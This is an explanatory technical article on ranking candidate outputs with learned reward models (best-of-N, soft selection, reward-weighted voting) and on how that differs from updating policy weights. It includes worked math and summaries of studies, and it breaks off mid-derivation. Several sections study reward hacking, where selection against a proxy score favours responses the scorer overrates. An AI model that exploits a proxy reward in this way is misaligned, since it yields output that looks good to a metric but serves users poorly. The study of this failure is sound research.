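# Using reward or preference signals to rank candidate actions before updating a policy

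## Policies, candidates and learned reward signals

Developers of language models, software agents and robots often use one model to propose many actions and a second, separately trained model to score the quality of each proposal. They can use the scores in two ways. Ranking means scoring several proposals and using the one with the highest score, without changing the model that produced them. Updating means changing that model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it produces high-scoring proposals more often.

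Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a lease. The model drafts four answers, and the scoring model gives them 0.4, 1.9, 0.9 and −0.6. The developer can show the user only the second answer. If the score was misleading, that user gets a bad answer, and the developer can restore the original behavior by switching off the scoring. The developer can instead train the model on the four scores, so that answers like the second become more probable and answers like the fourth less so. Every later answer then comes from a changed model, including answers to questions that nobody ever scored. To undo this, the developer has to go back to a saved copy of the old weights, because switching off the scoring model doesn't reverse the training.

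Choosing an answer to return and choosing answers to train on take similar code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows both, using the same scoring model. One function samples 16 answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The other program samples 16 answers to each prompt in a training set, keeps the top answer if its score clears a threshold, fine-tunes the model on the answers it kept, and repeats the process with the new model.

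The policy is the model that chooses actions. It is written π(y|x), the probability of action y in situation x. For a chatbot, x is the prompt and y is a whole response. For an agent that works in stages, x is everything that has happened so far and y may be a single step, such as a command or a movement of a robot arm. A candidate is an action that a developer has sampled from the policy but not yet used. A frozen policy is one whose weights stay fixed during ranking. Because a policy is a probability distribution, four draws on the same prompt usually give four different answers to rank.

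Developers choose how much a candidate includes. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. The model's individual actions were commands such as searching, scrolling or quoting a passage, but the candidates they ranked were complete answers, each with all the browsing that led to it.

The proxy reward is the score that the learned signal gives, and the true reward is the quality that the developer cares about. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, write the learned score as r̂ and the true utility as u, and stress that nobody observes u directly. Researchers estimate it, typically by asking people to judge a fresh batch of outputs. Ranking and updating both push r̂ up in the hope of raising u as well. When r̂ keeps rising but u no longer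 rises with it, the failure is called overoptimization or reward hacking.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People find it hard to write an ideal answer, and much easier to point to the better of two. So the usual training data for a reward model are comparisons: one prompt, two responses, and a person's choice. To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the scores:

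P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the second form, which shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. With a gap of 0, the probability is 50%. With a gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In the lease example, the best answer scored 1.9 and the runner-up 0.9, so the reward model predicts that the runner-up would win about one comparison in four.

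Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, show how the fitting goes. They took a language model that already wrote summaries of Reddit posts, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on people's choices between two summaries of the same post. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, was

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

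If the chosen summary scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient that widens the gap is almost three times as large (0.73 against 0.27). Most of the correction therefore goes to pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues note that if the underlying language model stays fixed and only the last layer learns, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses. A modest amount of data can be enough; Nakano and colleagues fitted their final reward models to around 16,000 comparisons, kept 5,500 more for evaluation, and counted a tie as half a win for each side.

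Since the formula uses only the gaps between scores, adding five points to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the predictions unchanged, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore place no direct constraint on how a score for a lease question compares with a score for a recipe. This does not affect ranking four answers to one prompt, which uses only their order. But the training program in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* applies a single threshold to all prompts, which treats scores from different questions as if they lay on one scale, and the comparisons alone do not guarantee that they do.

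The formula also assumes that everyone shares one set of hidden scores. Liu and colleagues list this as a weakness of the method, because people who supply comparisons differ in expertise, attention and values. One fix is to multiply the gap between scores by a reliability factor β for each person. For someone with β = 0.5, a gap of 1 predicts a 62% preference instead of 73%. This handles carelessness reasonably well but helps much less with real disagreement, where a prediction of 73% may mean that nearly three quarters of people always want answer A and the rest never do.

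In the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model was a fairly good proxy for human preferences, but its scores partly reflected length. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with people's choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, although its training comparisons came from Reddit posts. Two people agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it reported the wrong person doing something, the model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. But when a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only about 63% of the time, while other people chose it 76% of the time. A good average agreement rate can hide this kind of bias, which will affect both the ranking of candidates and the policy update.

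### Other signals that can rank

A reward model of this kind scores a finished response. A critic, also called a value function, estimates the reward still to come after a given action in a given situation, if a particular policy carries on from there. Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model that scored only complete summaries and a critic that estimated, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how the unfinished summary would turn out. They started the critic as a copy of the reward model and then trained it separately. A critic's estimates apply to the policy that supplied its training data. Another policy might do better or worse from the same point, just as a strong programmer may be able to finish a half-written program that a weak one could not.

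Builders of coding agents also use the word "critic" for a trained model that picks among finished attempts. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes one. With one attempt per task, the OpenHands agent solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. It solved 66.4% when the critic chose among five attempts per task, with no change to the agent's own model.

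Step-level scorers, or process reward models, grade each step on its merits. A step-level scorer should give a low score to a line of algebra with a sign error, but a critic may still give that line a high score if the policy usually corrects such errors later.

Developers can also skip the special training and use a model judge, which is a general-purpose language model prompted with the candidates and the criteria. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response over another with the probability that an AI system does, so the results depend on how closely the two probabilities match. Judges can also supply training data. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model chose between pairs of responses, and the developers trained on those choices instead of human ones.

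Checkers are programs that test an output directly, such as unit tests for code or a comparison with a known answer in mathematics. They use no learned model and usually return 1 or 0, which makes them far less noisy than human preferences. However, they cover only a narrow part of quality. A test suite doesn't measure tone or helpfulness, for example, and a checker alone cannot choose between two candidate programs that both pass. A pass is also only a proxy for correctness, because a program can pass every test and fail on an input that no test covers.

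### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Anyone who updates a policy needs to know how different the new one is from the old. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: sample responses from the new policy, compare the probability that the new policy gives each one with the probability that the old policy gave it, and average the logarithm of the ratio. As a formula, for a given prompt,

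D_KL(π_new ‖ π_old) = Σ_y π_new(y) × log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)).

If the old policy gives each of two possible answers a probability of 50% and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies changes it to 0.51. The divergence is zero only when the policies are identical, and infinite if the new policy can produce something the old one never could. For a language model, the divergences at successive tokens add up, so an average of 0.05 per token comes to 10 over a 200-token response.

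Nobody can sum over every possible response, so in practice researchers estimate the average from samples. Stiennon and colleagues built that estimate into training. They updated their summarizer with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes better-scored samples more probable in small steps, and the reward for each summary was

R = r − β × log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)),

with π_old the summarizer before the update. (This β is a weight on the penalty and has nothing to do with the reliability factor above.) They gave two reasons for the second term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps the summaries close to the kind that the reward model saw in its own training, which is where its scores deserve the most trust.

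KL divergence also applies to ranking. When a developer shows users only the highest-ranked of several candidates, the answers users see follow a different distribution from the policy's own, even though the weights haven't changed. KL divergence can therefore be used to track how strongly either ranking or training optimizes for the proxy.

### From search engines to post-training

Scoring options with a learned model and presenting the best is older than language models. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to "learning to rank", the work that trained search engines to order results using users' clicks and ratings. In 2020 they used one kind of learned score both to rank candidate summaries and to update the policy. Their main method was updating the policy with PPO. Human judges preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references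 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated such references. The update took a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

They also ran best-of-N, which samples N candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They used N up to 2,048, mostly to test the signals, because a metric is poor if choosing by it yields summaries that people dislike. Later rounds of human comparison included ranked summaries, so summaries selected using one reward model became training data for the next.

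Nakano and colleagues trained a WebGPT policy with PPO. They also sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers from a policy trained only to imitate human browsing, and ranked them with the same reward model they used for PPO. They left the PPO policy out of their main evaluations because it added little once answers were ranked. The best system generated 64 answers and showed the highest-ranked one. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

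Nakano and colleagues called this selection "rejection sampling". The name now also refers to a method that does change weights, by sampling candidates, discarding the poor ones and fine-tuning on the rest, so readers have to check which method is meant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statistical survey of the same title) describes rejection sampling as very widely used in preference fine-tuning but badly documented, with no agreed implementation. Developers apply it after instruction tuning, after reinforcement learning, or both.

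Recent training recipes mix the two uses. *Marathoner* (2026), a project on very long agent tasks, ran a large model, Kimi K3, on 53,000 tasks and kept only the runs that passed every unit test. It then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the 40,820 remaining runs, so the policy that produced the candidates was not the one that was updated. The preference stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for language models, is closer to the 2020 pattern. It updates the policy on the scores of an off-the-shelf reward model, with an added penalty on length.

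*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, was trained with two rounds of reinforcement learning, with retraining on filtered candidates in between. Its developers first updated a policy by reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards. They then drew four candidate chains of reasoning per question from the updated policy and filtered them, partly with the same checks, which left about a million examples. They retrained the earlier pre-training checkpoint on these examples and started the second round of reinforcement learning from the result. They said they added the intermediate step because reinforcement learning had improved the model's reasoning but was a resource-intensive way to produce more of it.

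## Choosing the best of N candidates from a frozen policy

Best-of-N samples N independent responses y₁, …, y_N to a prompt x from the frozen policy π(y|x). The scoring model gives each response a score r̂(x, y_i), and the program returns the response with the highest score, breaking any tie at random.

Best-of-N doesn't require access to the policy's weights or to the probabilities it gave its own responses. A company can therefore apply it to a model it reaches only through another firm's interface. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that uses customer feedback to improve a third-party in-car assistant.

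The choice depends only on the order of the scores. In the lease example, doubling all four scores or adding 100 to each would leave the second answer on top. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) use the logarithm of a classifier's probability as their reward, and note that ranking by the probability itself would pick the same response. The logarithm matters when they train a policy on the reward, because training depends on the gaps between scores.

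### What each extra candidate adds

Since only the order of scores matters, we can replace a response's score with its quantile u, the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. A response at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the policy's responses. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u. Q(u) rises with u if the signal is useful and is flat if it is useless.

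The best of N candidates lies at or below quantile u only if all N of them do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, N u^(N−1), and averaging Q over that density gives the expected true reward of the response that best-of-N returns:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of best-of-N on this identity, which was already standard. The identity assumes that no two responses have the same score.

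Suppose Q(u) = u, so that the average true reward rises linearly from 0 for the lowest-scored responses to 1 for the highest-scored. The integral is then N/(N+1), which is 0.50 for a single response, 0.80 for the best of 4 and 0.94 for the best of 16. One more candidate adds 1/((N+1)(N+2)), which is 0.167 for the second candidate, 0.033 for the fifth and 0.003 for the seventeenth. The gains shrink because a new candidate beats all N existing ones with probability 1/(N+1), and when it does, its average margin over the previous best is only 1/(N+2).

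For other quantile curves Q, Gui and colleagues give the value of one more candidate as ∫ u^N (1−u) dQ(u). The weight u^N (1−u) is largest near u = 1 − 1/N, so going beyond 16 candidates helps only if Q is still rising above about the 94th percentile. At N = 64, about half of the selected responses are in the top 1% of the policy's responses.

On some tasks, a large N helps much more than it does with the even slope. Suppose a coding model writes a working program 5% of the time, and a checker recognizes working programs perfectly. Q is then 0 up to the 95th percentile and 1 above it, and V(N) is 1 − 0.95^N. The success rate rises from 5% with one candidate to 19% with 4, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. The sixteenth candidate still adds more than two percentage points. But if the policy never writes a working program, no N will help, because best-of-N can't create coverage, which is what researchers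 call the probability that a policy already gives to good responses.

A developer can estimate V(N) for many values of N from one pool of responses if the true reward of each is known. The four lease answers, for example, form six possible pairs. The top-scored answer has the higher score in three of those pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. Weighting the true rewards by 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0 and summing them estimates the value of best-of-2. The same counting works for any N up to the size of the pool.

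Best-of-N can beat a single response from the same policy at most N/(N+1) of the time, as measured by the reward used for selection. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this limit in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. With 16 candidates the limit is 94%, because a new response will sometimes outscore all 16.

Theorists disagree about how good best-of-N is, partly because they measure success differently. Some analyses of expected true reward found that it is statistically inefficient and vulnerable to reward hacking. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead analyze win rate, which they argue is closer to how developers train and evaluate reward models. They proved that a properly tuned best-of-N is statistically and computationally optimal by that measure, under minimal conditions on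 the policy and the reward model. The choice of measure matters most when failures are rare but severe. A system that narrowly wins 90% of comparisons and loses the rest by a wide margin has a high win rate but may have a low average reward.

### How far selection moves the output

For best-of-N, the KL divergence of the selected responses from the policy's own follows from the same quantiles. Best-of-N is N u^(N−1) times as likely as the policy to produce a given response at quantile u. The logarithm of that ratio is log N + (N−1) log u. Among the responses that best-of-N returns, log u averages −1/N. The divergence is therefore

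log N − (N−1)/N.

This comes to 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 4.55 for N = 256. Once N is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69. The formula doesn't depend on the scoring model's accuracy, so a useless scorer moves the output as far as a good one.

The derivation treats every response as unique. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although Stiennon and colleagues, among others, had used it as if it were exact. In their example, Beirami and colleagues consider a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse answer only when all N samples are that answer, which has probability 1/2^N. The better answer's probability can rise only from 50% towards 100%, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, for any N. The formula's value keeps growing with N because it counts repeated samples as new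 responses.

| N | V(N) when Q(u) = u | log N − (N−1)/N | True divergence with two equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 4.55 | 0.69 |

Beirami and colleagues also show when the formula is safe to use. If the policy gives no single response a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ. With 16 candidates and δ at one in a million, the error is below 0.0005. A paragraph of free text usually meets that condition easily, but a yes-or-no answer is far from meeting it. For cases in between, they propose an estimator that uses the policy's probability for the selected response, so it requires access to probabilities that best-of-N itself doesn't need.

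### Soft selection, weighted votes and selection in blocks

N is a coarse control because it must be a whole number and the program always takes the maximum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a finer one. The program still draws and scores N candidates, but then picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/λ). The temperature λ sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. With λ = 1, the lease answers that scored 0.4, 1.9, 0.9 and −0.6 have probabilities of 13%, 60%, 22% and 5%. With λ = 0.25, the top answer's probability rises to 98%. As λ approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. As λ grows, it approaches picking uniformly at random, which is the same as using the policy without ranking.

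Soft best-of-N uses this rule because it approximates the policy that maximizes expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original policy. That optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π(y|x) exp(r/λ), and soft best-of-N approaches it as N grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the remaining divergence is at most sinh(1/(2λ))²/N, or less than 0.09 for λ = 0.5 and 16 candidates. The size of the scores now matters, not only their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so a developer who replaces the reward model has to set λ again. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that the softer choice helps most when the proxy reward is poor.

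Reward-weighted voting suits tasks with a short final answer. The program groups the candidates by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose six attempts at a math problem give these results:

- three attempts end in 18, with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3
- two end in 24, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6
- one ends in 30, with a score of 0.9.

Best-of-N returns 30, because that attempt has the highest single score. A plain majority vote returns 18. The weighted vote returns 24, because the scores for that answer add up to 1.3, compared with 0.9 and 0.8 for the others. Weighted voting also uses agreement among the policy's own attempts, which is evidence that doesn't come from the scoring model. But it needs positive scores, and adding a constant to all of them can change the winner. It also has no obvious use for essays or emails, where no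 two candidates give the same answer.

Block-wise selection samples several versions of the next block of a response, such as a sentence or a reasoning step, keeps the best and continues from there. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses a simplified model to show why this can need far fewer samples than ranking whole responses. In that model, a response consists of independent pieces, and its reward is the average of its pieces' rewards. Good and bad pieces even out in long responses, so these all have nearly the same reward, and the number of whole responses needed for a given gain grows exponentially with length.

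If a response has 20 pieces, each good with a probability of one half, the best of 16 whole responses has about 14 good pieces on average. Block-wise selection, which chooses the best of 4 versions of each piece, gives nearly 19 while generating only 80 pieces instead of 320. Matching that by ranking whole responses would take about 60,000 of them. The block-wise output is also much further from the original policy, with a KL divergence of about 9.2 against at most 1.84 for best-of-16, so part of its advantage comes from optimizing harder. It needs 80 scores instead of 16, and a scorer that can judge an unfinished response. Real text is also harder to select piece by piece than this example suggests, since a good sentence can lead into a bad argument. Beirami and colleagues report a smaller saving in practice, where block-wise selection generally reaches a similar tradeoff between reward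 and KL divergence with an N about ten times smaller.

### The cost of every query

Best-of-N requires N generations and N scores for every query. A service that answers a million questions a day with N = 16 writes 16 million responses and discards 15 million. In the Q(u) = u example, going from 4 candidates to 16 quadruples the number of generations and scores and adds 0.14 to the true reward, while going from 16 to 256 multiplies that number by another 16 and adds about 0.05.

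Waiting time grows more slowly than total computation, because the candidates can run in parallel. But the user has to wait for the slowest candidate and then for the scoring, and the program can't start displaying an answer until it has chosen one. Scoring can also take a large share of the computation. In the experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, a 20-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, and a 27-billion-parameter model scored each of them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. With 16 candidates, that makes 32 calls to the larger model for each prompt.

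### A good classifier that ranked only modestly well

Wiliński and colleagues tested whether examples of good responses are enough to build a reward without preference comparisons. Their method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers: the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, five measures of topic, and length. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products is trained to distinguish the example responses from the policy's own. The reward rises with the estimated probability that a response is one of the examples. GPT-5.1 wrote the examples, GPT-OSS-20B was the policy, and the researchers fitted separate classifiers for adult and child users, with 1,600 examples each.

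The classifiers separated the two sources well. Their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen example outscores a randomly chosen policy response, was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children, where 0.5 is chance level. The researchers then used the classifiers to pick the best of 16 candidate responses to each of 400 new prompts per audience. They compared each winner with a randomly chosen one of the 15 losing candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

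The selected response won 383 comparisons, lost 275 and tied 142. Excluding ties, it won 58.2% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.4% to 61.9%. The win rate was 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults. The interval for adults includes 50%, so the adult result alone doesn't establish a benefit. The opponent came from the same set of 16, so the selected response would never have lost if the signal had ranked them exactly as the judge did.

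Wiliński and colleagues suggest that low diversity among the candidates may explain the gap between the AUC and the win rate. To vary the candidates, they drew two from each of eight versions of the prompt with fairly random sampling, but the responses were still much alike. When candidates are nearly interchangeable, Q barely varies among them, so choosing the best one achieves little, however well the classifier separates them from GPT-5.1's writing. They didn't test this explanation by making the candidates more diverse.

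One control experiment suggests another cause. The AUC fell from about 0.87 in the original comparison to 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the instructions used for the examples and one with neutral instructions. Some of that drop may reflect smaller differences in quality, but a drop would also be expected if the classifier had partly learned to recognize which model wrote a response. That ability doesn't help with ranking, where the same model writes every candidate.

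### Reasoning rewards and voting

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed their training data to prevent that shortcut. They also learned a reward from examples, which were worked solutions. Their positive class included the policy's own solutions whenever the final answer matched the expert's, and their negative class included expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors, so both classes contained both styles of writing. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward learned without answer matching had an AUC of 0.62 for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and ranking by it added 4 points of accuracy. With answer matching and the most effective type of inserted error, the AUC was 0.85 and the gain was 18 points. They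 trained a separate policy on each reward, so not all of the difference is due to better ranking.

The main ranking experiment covered three models, three datasets and three versions of the reward, which scored a solution once at the end, every 15 tokens or at every token. The datasets were GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions). Best-of-16 beat a random pick from the same candidates in 26 of the 27 combinations and did 1 point worse in the other. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for a policy that solved 38.4% of GSM8K problems on its own. Many other gains were between 1 and 6 points. The candidates came from policies already trained on the reward that ranked them.

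To compare selection rules more cleanly, Fanconi and colleagues used models trained only to imitate the worked solutions. The table shows results for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, on GSM8K with the end-of-solution reward. The model solved 70.1% of problems with one attempt, and the entries are gains in percentage points.

| Candidates | Highest reward | Majority vote | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
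| 2 | +6.0 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| 3 | +8.1 | +7.5 | +9.2 |
| 5 | +9.9 | +10.9 | +12.3 |
| 8 | +10.5 | +13.0 | +13.9 |
| 16 | +11.3 | +15.6 | +16.4 |

With two candidates, a majority vote is nearly useless because two different answers tie, and a weighted vote is the same as picking the higher reward. As the number of candidates grows, correct answers tend to repeat while mistakes vary, so voting overtakes picking the highest reward. Across GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, picking the highest reward beat the plain vote in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and reward version at N = 2, but in only 5 of 18 at N = 16. At N = 16, the weighted vote was the best rule in 14 of the 18 combinations, and it beat choosing the candidate the policy gave the highest probability in every case.

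The rewards also worked on candidates from a model they weren't trained with. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards learned with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on each of the three datasets to rank solutions from Qwen2.5-7B. All 18 pairings of reward and task beat a random pick, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. However, increasing N sometimes made the results worse. For Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro with the end-of-solution reward, the gain from picking the highest-scoring candidate fell from 2.8 points with two candidates to −0.2 with 16. Schweisthal and colleagues also found that accuracy on GSM8K peaked and then fell as N increased, even as the winning scores kept rising.

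## Why ranking can get worse with more candidates, and how to limit it

Freezing the policy's weights does not prevent overoptimization. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and ranked them with a reward model called OASST. They varied only the number of answers, N. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

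A candidate can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Each extra candidate makes it more likely that the set includes a good response, but also more likely that it includes one the reward model badly overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

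### A defect in the top 1%

Take the earlier example in which the average true reward at score quantile u is Q(u) = u, and change one thing: the top 1% of scores now belong to worthless responses. Perhaps the reward model is overly fond of a certain kind of confident nonsense that the policy produces once in a hundred tries. Then

V(N) = ∫₀^0.99 u · N u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1) × 0.99^(N+1).

| N | Average score quantile of the winner | Chance that a worthless response wins | V(N) |
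|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 9% | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 15% | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 92% | 0.08 |

V(N) is the same at N = 9 and N = 10, and falls as N increases further. With 64 candidates, ranking is barely better than using a single response, and with 256 it is far worse. A developer who watched only the proxy scores would see steady improvement throughout the table.

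The usual tests of a reward model would barely detect the problem. If true reward equals u for every response below the 99th percentile and the responses above it are worthless, the model still orders 98% of random pairs correctly, because it misorders only pairs that include a worthless response.

With N candidates, adding one more raises the true reward by roughly 1/N², but it also raises the chance that a worthless response wins by about δ, the share of responses that are worthless. The true reward peaks where these balance, near N = 1/√δ, which is 10 for a defect in the top 1% of scores and 100 for one in the top 0.01%. Gui and colleagues proved that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a defect in the top δ of scores can change V(N) by at most 1 − (1−δ)^N. A defect in the top 0.01% can therefore shift the result of a test with 16 candidates per prompt by at most 0.0016, even if it would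 ruin a system that samples 10,000.

### Which kinds of error survive selection

Even a very noisy scorer doesn't necessarily make extra candidates harmful. Gui and colleagues proved that V(N) can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and noise alone doesn't guarantee that. To find out when Q falls, they modeled the score as the true reward plus an independent error, with the true reward confined to a fixed range. In this model, whether Q falls depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

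Suppose half the responses are correct, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. A response that scores 6 then has an error of 5 if it's correct and 6 if it's wrong. The probability density of an error of 5, divided by that of an error of 6, measures how strong the evidence is that the response is correct. The table gives this ratio for three scores and three error distributions.

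| Score | Gaussian errors (standard deviation 1) | Laplace errors (scale 1) | Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 245 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 6 trillion | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Large Gaussian errors are so rare that an extreme score is nearly conclusive evidence of a correct response, and V(N) keeps rising towards the best true reward the policy can produce. Laplace errors have fatter tails, and beyond some point a higher score adds no evidence. In this example, the odds that the response is correct stay at 2.7 to 1, so V(N) levels off with about 73% of the winners correct. Student's t errors are heavy-tailed, so huge errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. A score of 30 then almost certainly comes from a huge error, which is nearly as likely to fall on a wrong response as on a correct one. V(N) rises at first but eventually returns to 50%,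 the same as picking at random.

Gui and colleagues simulated these cases with up to 512 candidates. When the errors followed a t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward peaked and then fell at all six tested levels of correlation between score and true reward. With a stronger correlation, the fall was smaller and began at a larger N. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at 512 candidates. The theory predicts that it would also fall, but at a much larger N, so a curve that rises throughout a test may still fall beyond the tested range.

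Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a reward model may be much less reliable on bad responses, which can be unlike anything in its training data. In that case, ranking can get worse with more candidates even if the errors are Gaussian. Suppose correct responses score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. If the policy produces equal numbers of each, 70% of the responses that score above 1.5 are correct, but only half of those above 2 and about 2% of those above 3. Correct responses have a clearly higher average score, yet with a large enough N, the top-scoring response will almost always be wrong. In the worst of the simulations of this case, best-of-N fell well below random selection. One of the scorers that failed ordered about 83% of pairs correctly.

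### How often real reward models fail this way

Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in a public collection of responses with known correctness. It has 32 responses per prompt, from four policies, on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Python programming and instruction following. They tested 13 reward models on each task, comparing the highest-scoring eighth of responses with the average response. The highest-scoring eighth was worse in six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all of them in programming.

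With Eurus-RM-7B, one of the six models, correctness peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, correctness fell from the second candidate on, and the loss reached between 7.6 and 17.1 points by N = 32. One of these three was Nemotron-340B, so large size did not prevent the decline. The researchers did not establish what in the programs caused the ranking errors. The risk also depended on which policy had generated the programs.

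Six out of 65 is only partly reassuring. A pool of 32 responses gives little information about the top 1% of scores, and the OASST failures on GSM8K show that more candidates can hurt on mathematics too when the reward model is weak and N is in the hundreds. Gui and colleagues found another mathematics failure when they gave a reward model called Tulu up to 256 answers per problem without the questions. Its accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower by N = 256. Accuracy didn't clearly fall when they restored the questions, or when they replaced each question with a placeholder and kept the normal chat format, so the change of format may have hurt accuracy more than the missing information did.

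They also tested a way to set a limit on N, which works as follows:

1. Split a task's prompts into two halves.
2. On one half, check whether the four top-scored responses out of 32 are worse on average than all 32.
3. If they are, cap N at the value that gives the highest true reward on that half. Otherwise keep N = 32.
4. Measure the result on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

This gave 130 tests. The cap brought a clear gain in nine, eight of them in programming and one in science questions. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain over always using 32 candidates was less than one percentage point, but in the six bad combinations it was 9.2 points. Soft best-of-N produced nearly the same gain. Ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as the check on the top four did. The check's main advantage is that it leads directly to a value of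 N. It needs responses with known true rewards, and it can't detect a defect too rare to show up among 32 responses.

### How much a scoring error can cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much best-of-N can lose to an imperfect reward model without assuming any particular shape of error. They measure regret, which is the average true reward of some good comparison policy π* minus that of the responses best-of-N returns. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, their bound is

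regret ≲ C/N + √(N ε²).

The coverage term is C/N, where C is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over responses y drawn from π*. C measures how much more likely those responses are under π* than under the frozen policy π. If π is right 5% of the time and π* is π restricted to its correct answers, each correct answer is 20 times as likely under π*, so C = 20. The term shrinks as N grows because more candidates make it more likely that at least one is as good as a response from π*.

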